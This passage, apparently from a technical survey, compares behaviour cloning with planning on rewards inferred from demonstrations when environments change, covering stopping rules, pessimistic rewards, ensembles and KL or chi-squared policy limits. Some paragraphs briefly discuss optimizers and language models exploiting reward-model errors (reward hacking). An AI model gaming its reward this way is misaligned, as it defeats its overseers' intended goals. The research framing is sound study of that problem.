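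In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) tested chunking with scripted demonstrators that imitate the way people move a robot arm. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Policies that used chunks of 25 actions did far better. Compounding error seems to explain only part of the difference. The demonstrator was also following a plan that could not be fully inferred from the current state, and a chunk captures more of that plan. In a changed environment, however, a robot that uses chunks cannot react to anything new until the current chunk ends.

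Another of Park and Levine's experiments suggests that a copied policy can have hidden errors much like those of an inferred reward. They trained policies on the same information but rescaled the inputs in different ways. The policies had almost identical errors on training and validation data, but their success rates differed widely because they behaved differently in the states they reached when acting on their own. However, a copied policy reaches such states by accident, while a planner may head for them because the inferred reward is wrong there.

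### When the demonstrated actions no longer work

A perfect copy can also fail, because new dynamics may change the right action. A copy of the parcel robot's demonstrator still drives up the ramp when it is wet, as does the planner with the shaped reward, so copying gives no advantage there. Only a planner with the correct reward would switch to the lift.

The copier does much worse if the demonstrated route is closed. Suppose the storeroom door is open, but a barrier blocks the last corridor cell. The copier enters the first two cells and then pushes against the barrier until the episode ends at step 20. If each failed attempt gives a reward of −1, as entering a corridor cell does, the copier's return is −2 − 18 = −20. A planner that knows about the barrier reaches the goal through the storeroom. The table compares true returns. In every row, the planner uses the inferred reward of −1 for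 the storeroom.

| Target environment | Copier | Planner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom open, true reward −10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Storeroom open, true reward −1 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Storeroom open, true reward −10, corridor blocked | −20 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the planner still predicts a return of 9 and gets 0, but the error does no harm because there is no better route. The demonstrations were the same in all three cases, so an engineer cannot use them to decide whether to copy or plan. An engineer who knew the target's dynamics could at least identify the third case.

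Copied policies can also lose their advantage when the start states change. When Szot and colleagues changed a robot arm's start and goal positions, cloning succeeded less often than planning with the BC-IRL reward in every test. Lazzati and Metelli warn that transferring the observed policy to a new environment can fail, but they also say that planning with an arbitrary feasible reward is often overly optimistic.

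### A comparison in unseen environments

Villin and colleagues compared copying and planning in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. In each of 20 repetitions, they generated ten training environments with deterministic dynamics. Each method then received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps from an entropy-regularized expert. They tested both methods in 1,000 new environments with random dynamics and the same true reward as in training.

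Single-environment IRL, behaviour cloning and GAIL (Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method) used one training environment, and the other methods used several. RIME, an imitation method, learns one policy from demonstrations under different dynamics and is meant to make that policy robust to further changes. The methods that learned a reward computed a new policy for each test environment, while cloning and RIME used the same policy in all of them.

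The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, over the 1,000 test environments. Regret here includes an entropy bonus as well as the return. Rewards transferred about equally well between any two environments in the "uniform" training sets, while some pairs in the "arbitrary" sets were much more alike than others.

| Method | Training environments | Policy in each test | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
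|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | One | New plan | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | New plan | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | Same policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | Same policy | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | Several | New plan | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, actively choosing environments | Several | New plan | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one environment, cloning's worst regret was 17% lower than IRL's in the uniform case and 18% lower in the arbitrary case. The standard errors are at most 0.18, so the difference is not just noise. Replanning with a poorly determined reward was worse than not replanning. In the arbitrary case, cloning from one environment did almost as well as IRL that cycled through all ten environments.

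The invariance argument does not explain this advantage, because the test environments had new dynamics throughout and the cloned policy's path could change from the first step. A more likely explanation is that demonstrations from one environment left part of the reward undetermined, and planning under new dynamics exposed the errors. The experiment does not separate errors due to potential shaping from errors at unreachable states like the storeroom. Its results also cover only the worst of 1,000 cases, so IRL might have done better than cloning on average.

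The ranking reversed when IRL could learn from several environments. With active selection, its worst regret in the uniform case was about a fifth of cloning's. That comparison favours IRL, because cloning had data from only one environment. RIME is a fairer comparison, and its worst regret of 4.91 was close to the 3.15 for IRL when it took the environments in turn. Varied demonstrations can therefore make a single copied policy much more robust, although RIME lost this advantage in the arbitrary case.

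Villin and colleagues also tested training sets in which all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward. All the methods then performed similarly on the training environments, and imitation remained competitive. All these tests used small sets of states and a separate reward weight for each state and action, so they provide little evidence about neural-network rewards, which may extrapolate in other ways.

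### Stopping in unfamiliar states

A copier could stop, or hand over to a person, when the demonstrations no longer indicate what to do. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) call this "selective imitation" in *Learning When to Stop*. They point out that ordinary cloning, even with unlimited data, can do arbitrarily badly when the target environment leads to states the demonstrations do not cover.

Their learner receives two kinds of recordings. In the source environment, it sees the demonstrator's states and actions. In the target, it sees only the states that the same demonstrator passes through, as in dashcam footage without a record of the steering. It must then produce a policy and a stopping rule that meet two requirements:

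- The policy rarely stops in the source environment.
- In the target environment, its expected cost up to the moment it stops is not much higher than the demonstrator's would be up to the same stopping rule.

The first requirement rules out a policy that avoids all errors by never starting. Goel and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards.

For deterministic policies, the method first finds every candidate policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It picks one of these to control the robot and a few others as *validators*. The robot acts as long as all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. A disagreement means the demonstrations are consistent with at least two actions in that state, so they don't determine which one the demonstrator would take.

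Using every remaining candidate as a validator could make the robot stop too often, so the method needs a small set that still catches most errors. Suppose K validators and one extra candidate are drawn at random from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the robot's policy, so the chance that the extra candidate disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), or 10% with nine validators. Goel and colleagues use a game-theoretic argument to extend this result to any candidate, including the demonstrator's unknown policy. The validators are therefore likely to stop the robot before it first does something the demonstrator would not.

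With n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate in the source and the regret in the target are both at most on the order of √(log|Π| / n), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and regret is measured as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. The bounds hold however the dynamics change, and the horizon matters only through that cost and the number of candidates.

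However, the constants in the theorem's bounds are large. With 1,000 candidate policies, 30,000 recordings from each environment and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees a stopping rate of at most about 7% and a regret of at most about 28% of the largest cost. Without further assumptions about the change in dynamics, it does not limit how often the robot stops in the target environment. The basic version also counts no cost after stopping, which may be reasonable for a robot in a corridor but not for a car on a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the demonstrator takes over and costs continue to the end of the episode.

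If policies are random, two candidates may differ slightly in every state without any single difference mattering. The stopping rule then adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops the robot when the total exceeds a threshold. The guarantee is weaker in this case, and when labelled demonstrations are the limiting factor, halving the error bound takes about 32 times as many.

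In the storeroom example, all the candidates that fit the demonstrations agree along the corridor, so the selective copier never stops there and earns 7. If the corridor is blocked and the state records only the robot's position, all the candidates still choose to move forward, and the robot keeps pushing against the barrier. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the robot with the demonstrator's old policy, not with the best policy for the target. The rule detects unfamiliar states, but it may miss familiar states in which the usual action no longer works.

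Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a simulated lunar lander. The learner had 30 labelled trajectories without wind and 30 state-only trajectories with wind and a stronger initial push. It used three validators, and the expert took over whenever the rule stopped the learner. At a suitable threshold, the learner almost never handed over control without wind but often did in wind. At higher thresholds, it handed over less often, and its performance worsened towards that of ordinary cloning.

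The recordings from the target environment could also help a planner. If they showed an optimal demonstrator walking past the open storeroom door, they would rule out the mistaken reward of −1, as in the earlier calculation.

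## Lowering the inferred reward where evidence is thin

The planner sent the robot through the storeroom because it gave an inferred reward of −1, which no evidence supported, the same weight as the rewards in the corridor. One remedy is to subtract an allowance for error from every inferred reward, making the allowance larger where the evidence is thinner. Researchers call the result a *conservative* or *pessimistic* reward. They developed the idea mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed recordings that include the rewards and cannot try actions itself.

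### The penalty bound

Let u(s, a) be a number at least as large as the error in the inferred reward, so that |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ u(s, a) for every state and action. The planner uses r̂ − u in place of r̂. Write π_u for the policy with the highest return under this lower reward in the target environment, and U(π) for the expected total of u along a policy π. Then, for any comparison policy π,

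J(π; r) − J(π_u; r) ≤ 2U(π).

The proof has three steps:

1. The penalized reward is never above the true one, so J(π_u; r) ≥ J(π_u; r̂ − u).
2. No policy does better than π_u under the penalized reward, so J(π_u; r̂ − u) ≥ J(π; r̂ − u) = J(π; r̂) − U(π).
3. The inferred reward is at most u below the true one, so J(π; r̂) ≥ J(π; r) − U(π).

Together these give J(π_u; r) ≥ J(π; r) − 2U(π). The factor of 2 is there because the penalty lowers the comparison policy's predicted return by U(π), and r̂ may already underestimate that return by up to U(π).

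In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved a bound of this form for errors in a learned dynamics model. Jin and colleagues proved a similar bound for penalties on values. The version above assumes that the agent knows the target dynamics and that only the reward is wrong.

The bound in the earlier regret decomposition included the overestimate along the planned policy. The new bound drops that term and depends only on u along the comparison policy, so poorly understood routes elsewhere in the building do not weaken it, however many there are. If the comparison policy copies the demonstrator and stays where u is small, the planner can do only slightly worse than copying. The bound against the best policy is weak if that policy passes through poorly covered states. Jin and colleagues show that some such loss is unavoidable. For tasks whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features,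 they prove that no method can improve on their guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

In the earlier example with 100 worthless new routes, the planner made a mistake 98% of the time. Subtracting 8, or two standard deviations, from each new route's prediction reduces this to about 1%. A penalty of 8 is too small to meet the theorem's condition, because with 100 routes at least one error will probably exceed it. A penalty of about 14 would cover all 100 errors, and so make the bound hold, with 95% probability.

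### The storeroom with a penalty

Suppose a designer subtracts a penalty λ from the storeroom's inferred reward of −1 and nothing from the other cells. The storeroom route then appears to return 9 − λ, so the robot takes the corridor once λ exceeds 2. Although the error in the inferred reward is 9, a penalty just above 2 is enough because the storeroom route appeared to return only 2 more than the corridor.

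If the storeroom's true reward were −1, this caution would reduce the robot's return from 9 to 7. Now suppose the corridor is blocked and the robot can stand still at the start for a return of 0. The robot still takes the storeroom route as long as the route's penalized return is above 0, and it stands still once the penalty exceeds 9.

| Routes open | Penalty λ | Robot's choice | Regret if the storeroom's true reward is −10 | Regret if it is −1 |
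|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor and storeroom | Below 2 | Storeroom | 7 | 0 |
| Corridor and storeroom | Above 2 | Corridor | 0 | 2 |
| Storeroom only | Below 9 | Storeroom | 0 | 0 |
| Storeroom only | Above 9 | Stand still | 0 | 9 |

The minimum penalty needed to keep the robot out of the storeroom depends on the building. A penalty between 2 and 9 looks like a good compromise, but it has to exceed 4 with a corridor of five cells and 8 with a corridor of nine. A penalty of 9, the full size of the error, is enough in every building where the corridor is the better route. Any larger penalty would make the robot stand still when the corridor is blocked.

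The form of the penalty also affects whether the agent can take risks. Yu and colleagues contrast their method with MOReL, another offline method, which ends a simulated episode as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. Their method instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the agent can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states if the gain is large enough.

### How CLARE builds a conservative reward

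*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds caution into the reward while fitting it. The method uses two sets of recorded state-action pairs without rewards, one from an expert and a mixed set from less competent policies. It learns a model of the dynamics from both sets, so it can simulate a policy without acting in the real environment. It then alternates between adjusting the reward and improving the policy in simulation.

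To adjust the reward, the method minimizes

L(r) = Z · E_sim[r] − E_expert[r] − E_data[β · r] + Z · E[r²].

Here E_sim is an average over the pairs that the current policy visits in simulation, E_expert is an average over the expert's pairs, and E_data is an average over all recorded pairs. Minimizing L lowers the reward on pairs the simulated policy visits and raises it on the expert's pairs. If the policy visits pairs far from the recorded data, nothing offsets the reduction there. The weight β(s, a) raises or lowers the reward of each recorded pair, and the last term discourages extreme rewards. Z is 1 plus the average weight. If every β is zero, the method reduces to maximum-entropy IRL with a learned dynamics model.

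The weights depend on c(s, a), an estimate of how wrong the dynamics model is. Yue and colleagues train several neural networks to predict the next state and the uncertainty of their own prediction, and take the largest predicted uncertainty as c. The user chooses a threshold τ, which determines the weights as follows:

- Recorded pairs with c at or below τ all receive the same positive weight.
- Expert pairs with c above τ receive a negative weight that exactly cancels their effect in the expert term.
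- Mixed pairs with c above τ receive zero.

For example, suppose there are 100 expert pairs and 400 mixed pairs, and the model is unreliable for 20 of the expert pairs and 180 of the mixed ones. The method removes the 20 expert pairs, which held a fifth of the expert's weight, and spreads that fifth evenly over the 300 reliable pairs. The reliable expert pairs then hold about 85% of the weight and the reliable mixed pairs about 15%. Yue and colleagues prove that the method seeks a policy whose simulated occupancy is close to this weighted mixture, while also maximizing an entropy bonus.

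They chose the weights to minimize a bound on the gap between the expert's return and the learner's. For rewards between −1 and 1, and returns expressed as a discounted average per step, the gap is at most

(2γ / (1 − γ)) × (average error of the dynamics model along the policy's simulated path)
+ 2 × (distance between the policy's simulated occupancy and the expert's recorded one)
+ 2 × (distance between the expert's recorded and true occupancies).

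Errors and distances are measured in total variation. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on the model's error is 198, so an average error of just over 1% makes the bound exceed 2, the largest possible gap.

A policy with the expert's occupancy earns the expert's return under any reward function, so the theorem guarantees successful imitation in the expert's own environment. The inferred reward does not appear in this bound, so the theorem does not limit that reward's error in other environments.

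### CLARE's results

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each experiment used 10,000 recorded state-action pairs, either all from an expert or split evenly between an expert and a weaker policy. The table shows average true returns over seven runs, for expert data alone and for the mixture with random behaviour.

| Robot | Expert | CLARE, expert data | Cloning, expert data | CLARE, half random | Cloning, half random |
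|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,874 | 18 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 1,436 | 1,892 | 110 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 1,960 | −428 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 242 | 1,114 | −87 |

Across all three data mixtures, CLARE had the highest return in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Hopper with expert data, where a method called IQ-Learn scored 2,854. CLARE was still well below the expert on Half-Cheetah. In a separate Half-Cheetah test with 50,000 pairs from a moderately competent policy, it needed about 50,000 expert pairs as well to match the expert.

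The mixed data helped only when it was reasonably good. With 5,000 expert pairs alone, CLARE scored 1,714 on Half-Cheetah. Adding 5,000 pairs from a moderately competent policy raised the score to 4,889, but adding 5,000 random pairs instead lowered it to 1,114.

The experiments also show that too much caution lowers the return. With a lower τ, CLARE relies on the dynamics model in fewer places. Of the three values tested, the middle one, 0.6, worked best in nine of the 12 settings, and the most cautious, 0.4, worked best in the other three. With expert data on Hopper, moving from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced the return from 2,606 to 1,954. Yue and colleagues picked the τ that scored best in each experiment, but a user with only recordings could not measure those scores.

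These tests limited the amount and quality of the data but did not change the environment. In another test, the experimenters froze the inferred reward and trained a new agent on it by trial and error. The agent learned well, and more steadily than with the true reward, but it was controlling the same robot under the same dynamics. The results are evidence that CLARE works with sparse data, but they do not show whether its rewards transfer to new environments.

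In the storeroom example, CLARE's result would depend on its dynamics model. If the model was learned while the door was shut, no simulated policy would enter the storeroom, so the loss would not lower the storeroom's reward. The network would have to extrapolate, as in ordinary IRL. If an engineer opened the door in the model before fitting the reward, simulated policies could enter the storeroom and the loss would lower its reward. This would happen whether the true reward was −10 or −1, because the demonstrations are the same in both cases.

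### Penalizing values

When rewards are in the recordings, many methods penalize the *value* Q(s, a), the predicted return after taking an action, and leave the reward alone. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning (CQL). As Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, sets it out, CQL adds a term to the usual objective for learning values:

α × { average Q over a broad range of actions − average Q over the recorded actions }.

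Both averages use recorded states. Minimizing this term lowers the values of actions that nobody tried in those states, and α controls by how much. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of offline reinforcement learning, places CQL among the best-performing methods, but notes that CQL's update omits a step that the theoretical analysis requires.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that classic value pessimism, a strict penalty on values, is equivalent to giving every state-action pair outside the recordings the lowest possible reward. The paper argues for doing without such penalties.

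Milder penalties can allow an agent to go well beyond its data. Yu and colleagues subtracted a multiple of their dynamics model's estimated error from the reward. This beat the same kind of method without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard sets of recordings. They then relabelled recordings of a simulated cheetah running with a known reward for jumping, and trained a new policy on them. It scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run. On one narrow set of recordings from Hopper, however, cloning scored 112 and the penalized method scored 24. The rewards in all these tests were recorded or known, so the penalty mainly had to account for errors in the dynamics model.

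IRL has no such advantage. Yue and colleagues tried a planner with a value penalty inside maximum-entropy IRL, without CLARE's weights on the reward. The penalty did not make up for a badly fitted reward. With 10,000 expert pairs, returns on the four robots were between about 0 and 48, far below even behavioral cloning.

### Conservative offline IRL since CLARE

Park's method uses CQL within IRL. It learns cautious values under the current reward, then fits the reward to the difference between the value of a recorded action and the discounted value of the next state. With a single demonstration, it outperformed cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four simulated robots. On the fourth, Half-Cheetah, it scored slightly below one of them, ValueDICE. Park evaluated each reward by training a new policy on it in the unchanged environment.

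This arrangement is weak in a changed environment because the penalty acts on the values, while the method fits the reward only to recorded steps. A user who keeps the reward and plans again in the target environment discards the cautious values, and the storeroom's reward is then another extrapolation. Park's theory shows that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the inferred reward, but many rewards that mislead a planner also meet that condition.

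Offline ML-IRL, a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues, adds an uncertainty penalty when computing a policy in a learned dynamics model. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the method's guarantees on reward error assume linear dynamics and a reasonably accurate model, and do not extend directly to neural networks.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) compared Offline ML-IRL with cloning and with the paper's own method, DistIRL. DistIRL infers a probability distribution for each reward and trains a policy to do well in its worst outcomes, which in most tests meant the worst 5%. In one set of experiments, robots risked a large random penalty for moving too fast or leaning too far, and the experts had learned to avoid it. The methods received ten demonstrations.

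| Method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

Wu and colleagues attribute Offline ML-IRL's poor performance to its dynamics model, which was trained on data from agents that ignored the risk and so behaved differently from the experts. On ordinary tasks without random penalties, Offline ML-IRL did better than cloning on all three robots, and on Half-Cheetah it also beat DistIRL, although it used more data.

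DistIRL's caution differs in kind from the penalty u. Its distributions are meant to capture rewards that vary from one occasion to the next, such as a penalty that applies one time in ten. The width of a distribution is therefore not a reliable sign of how strong the evidence is. Wu and colleagues also say that their method does not uniquely recover the true reward.

### Estimating the error

The main objection to all these penalties is that nobody knows u. With the storeroom door shut, the error of 9 cannot be calculated from the demonstrations. Dynamics models have the same problem. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the true model error cannot be calculated from data and proposes a learned measure of distance instead. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee, though it worked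 well in their tests.

If u is too small, r̂ − u still exceeds r in some states. The excess along the planned policy then reappears in the regret bound, and the planner again favours states where the excess is large. With a penalty of 1 in the storeroom, the route through it still scores 8 against the corridor's 7, and the robot still loses 7.

Visit counts can be a poor basis for u when rewards are inferred from demonstrations. In Jin and colleagues' method, when every state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair occurs in the recordings. A pair that never occurs gets a penalty as large as the full range of possible values. This makes sense when each recording includes a reward, because more recordings give a better average. Demonstrations contain no rewards, so a thousand of them along the same corridor can leave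 its rewards as uncertain as one did.

Even when u equals the exact size of every error, the penalty does not always help. The parcel robot's shaped reward overestimated the ramp by 4 and the lift by 3, and underestimated the two handovers by the same amounts. Subtracting the size of each error leaves 0 for the ramp and the lift, −4 for handing over on the platform and −3 in the office. The wet ramp reaches the platform half the time, so its penalized return is −2, compared with −3 for the lift. The robot still takes the ramp and has a regret of 1, which is within the theorem's bound of 12. The penalty fails because it subtracts the size of each error separately, including errors that would have cancelled along the route.

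### Disagreement between models

A common estimate of u is the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models fitted to the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. The models should agree more closely where the evidence is good and can differ elsewhere. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives some support for this. It reports meaningful differences, rather than just noise, between ten reward estimates trained on the same human preferences for a language model's responses.

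The models' disagreement about the storeroom would depend on how the programmer set them up. If five linear models all start with a weight of 0, they all still give the storeroom 0 after training, so the penalty for disagreement is zero. If they start at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, they keep those values, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Their average is 0, so the storeroom route appears to return 10, and the designer would have to multiply the standard deviation by more than 2.1 to keep the robot in the corridor. Covering the full error of 10 would take a multiplier of about 7. A small penalty on large weights would pull all five models towards 0, reducing their disagreement without any new evidence.

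Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limitation with a simple model. Suppose each of J models has an error made up of a shared part and an independent part of its own. Then

variance of the average model's error = shared variance + individual variance / J,

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J.

The shared variance does not appear in the second line. With five models, a shared variance of 16 and an individual variance of 1, the average of the models is typically wrong by about 4, but the models differ from it by only about 0.9. Models can also disagree widely while their errors mostly cancel in the average.

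They prove that the ensemble alone cannot fix this. If any function of the options that averages to zero is added to the true quality and subtracted from every model's error, all the scores stay the same, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Detecting a shared error requires either an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

Adding more models of the same kind helps little. When the correlation between their errors is ρ, J models reduce the variance only as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce it as much as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models reduces it more than 2 independent ones would.

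Experiments with language models support this. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because all the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles generalized better when their members had different random seeds in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage.

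### Making the penalty larger or more reliable

One reply to the objection is to make the models more independent. Many ensembles save computation by sharing most of a network and giving each member only its own final layer. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) points out that such members cannot represent uncertainty that the shared part lacks. In its tests on models of a robot's dynamics, training five separate networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0, but those networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. With the sizes matched, the improvement was a factor of 1.8, which that comparison could not distinguish from chance. Separate networks can still share an error when they learn from the same data.

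Another reply is to treat the error as unknown where the estimate of u is not valid. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an estimated error in well-understood regions and the full range of possible values elsewhere, and the factor-of-2 bound still holds. The paper deals with errors in dynamics, but the same idea works for rewards if a designer knows the lowest and highest values they can take. If every reward lies between −10 and +10, the safe choice is to treat the storeroom as worth −10, so that its route appears to return 0 and the robot takes the corridor.

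This gives a guarantee without estimating anything about the storeroom, but the designer has to set the limits, because they can't be learned from the demonstrations. It also removes most of the reason for inferring a reward. The robot would refuse every new shortcut that crossed even one unfamiliar cell, unless the familiar route had a negative value. It could still recombine familiar cells, for example by joining parts of two demonstrated routes.

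Too much caution can keep a learner from identifying the best option. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which a learner assigns each response its worst-case reward, the lowest consistent with its data. The two responses at issue both get 0, so the learner can't pick out a good one, however carefully it reasons.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training language models more conservatively on recorded data can make them exploit reward errors more when they later learn by trial and error. This conservative training restricts the policy rather than the reward, but the same problem could also affect any method that fits cautiously to old data and then lets the agent optimize freely in a new setting.

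## Keeping the planner close to demonstrated behaviour

A designer can leave the inferred reward r̂ unchanged and restrict the policy, instead of lowering r̂ where evidence is limited. The agent then optimizes r̂ only in situations like those in the demonstrations. The restriction can apply to the states the agent visits or to the actions it chooses, and in a changed environment these two kinds of restriction can lead to opposite decisions.

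### The coverage bound

For this calculation, let occupancy be the share of all steps spent on each state-action pair. The shares add up to 1, and a return is an average per step. Let d be the demonstrator's occupancy in the source environment and μ the planned policy's occupancy in the target. The average size of the reward error on the demonstrations is

ε = Σ d(s, a) × |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|.

Now impose the limit on occupancy mentioned earlier, μ(s, a) ≤ C × d(s, a) for every pair. The error in the planned policy's predicted return is then at most

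Σ μ(s, a) × |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ C × Σ d(s, a) × |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| = Cε.

With an average error of 0.1 per step and C = 3, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.3 per step. In an earlier example, the reward was 9 too high in a state that accounted for a thousandth of the demonstrator's visits. With C = 3, the agent can spend at most three thousandths of its steps there, so this error adds at most 0.027 per step to the prediction.

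The requirement also limits how much worse than the demonstrator the agent can do. Suppose some policy in the target environment reproduces d exactly. That policy meets the requirement, so the planner's choice must have at least as high a predicted return. The true loss is therefore at most the sum of |μ − d| × |r̂ − r|. When C is 2 or more, |μ − d| is at most (C − 1) × d, so the loss is at most (C − 1)ε, or 0.2 per step in the example. When C = 1, the shares can add up to 1 only if μ = d, so the planner can only copy the demonstrator.

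The demonstrations contain no rewards, so they do not show how large ε is, and it may be large. The parcel robot's shaped reward was wrong by 4 both for driving up the ramp and for handing over the parcel on the platform. If a demonstrator always took that route, ε would be 4 and the bound would be useless. A robot restricted to the demonstrated actions would still drive up the wet ramp. Restricting the policy mainly protects against reward extrapolation errors, such as the one in the storeroom.

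### Three ways to limit the policy

The simplest restriction is a hard limit that allows only states, or state-action pairs, that occur in the demonstrations. It keeps the robot in the corridor when the storeroom door opens. However, it does not set a value for C, so the agent may spend all its time on a pair that the demonstrator tried once. In continuous tasks, exact states rarely recur, so the designer also needs a rule for which states count as familiar.

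A softer restriction limits the divergence between the planned occupancy μ and the demonstrated occupancy d. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which is the average of μ/d − 1 over the planned policy's steps. If μ never exceeds C × d, then χ² is at most C − 1. Limiting χ² instead allows μ/d to exceed C at a few state-action pairs, as long as the average stays low.

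Their main theorem applies to any imperfect reward, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. Let ρ be the correlation between the inferred and true rewards over the steps of a trusted *base policy*, such as a model of human behaviour. Measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × { predicted gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) }.

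With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6. A predicted gain of 0.7 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, but a predicted gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any improvement. If the planned policy does anything the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. The proof uses only the two occupancies and the two rewards, so it still holds if d comes from the source environment and μ from the target. In that case, the baseline is the demonstrator's return in the source environment.

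The most common restriction in practice compares actions rather than occupancies. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(π / π_clone) over the actions that the new policy π chooses, where π_clone is a cloned policy. As *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) sets out, a designer can impose this either as a fixed limit or as a penalty. In the penalty version, the planner maximizes

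J(π; r̂) − λ × (expected total KL divergence from π_clone along π's path),

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the clone. Developers of language models commonly use such a penalty, because both policies' action probabilities are easy to compute. Occupancies are harder to compare. Laidlaw and colleagues train a separate network to tell the two policies' steps apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

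### Similar actions can lead to different states

Even without a change of environment, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which a policy chooses insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. The reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

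They compared the two kinds of restriction in four simulated tasks. The table shows each method's median true return over five runs, using the penalty weight that gave that method its best result. Returns for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No restriction | KL on actions | χ² on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
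| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every restricted policy avoided the collapse that followed unrestricted optimization, but only the policies optimized with the occupancy penalty clearly improved on the base policy in all four tasks. Choosing the best weight required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. The base policy and the new policy also operated in the same environment.

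When the dynamics change, a policy can match the demonstrated actions perfectly and still visit entirely different states. Suppose the robot moves to a mirror-image building. In the old one, the left-hand door at the start led to the corridor and the right-hand door, which was shut, led to the storeroom. In the new one, both doors are open, the left-hand door leads to the storeroom and the right-hand door to the corridor. The three restrictions now have different effects:

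- A strict limit on actions sends the robot through the left-hand door, as demonstrated, and it earns 0.
- A limit on states sends it through the right-hand door to the familiar corridor, and it earns 7.
- A limit on state-action pairs leaves it no way to the goal, because nobody demonstrated the right-hand door and the left-hand one leads to an unfamiliar cell.

The limit on states does best here because the true reward depends only on the cell. If the reward also depended on the action, staying in familiar cells would be less of a safeguard.

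But a limit on states can be impossible to meet, because the demonstrated occupancy obeys the old dynamics and may be unattainable under the new ones. If every step on an icy road carries a 0.1% chance of sliding into a ditch, and no demonstration includes the ditch, then any policy that drives on the ice breaks the limit for every finite C. The chi-squared divergence is infinite for all of these policies, so it can't distinguish a careful driver from a reckless one.

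The blocked corridor causes a milder version of the problem. In the demonstrations, the robot made a fifth of its visits to each of five places: the start, the three corridor cells and the goal. With the last corridor cell blocked and the storeroom off limits, it can reach only the start and the first two corridor cells, which received three fifths of the demonstrated visits. Their shares must now add up to 1, so at least one must grow by a factor of 5/3 or more, and no policy can satisfy C = 1.5. With C = 3, a policy can satisfy the constraint by wandering between these three places, but it never reaches the goal.

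A limit on KL divergence from a cloned policy can always be met, because the clone's divergence from itself is zero. The designer can therefore always compute a policy, though it may behave no better than a clone pushing against the barrier. A practical compromise is to penalize unfamiliar states by a finite amount, but the designer then has to choose the size of the penalty again.

### Quantilizers

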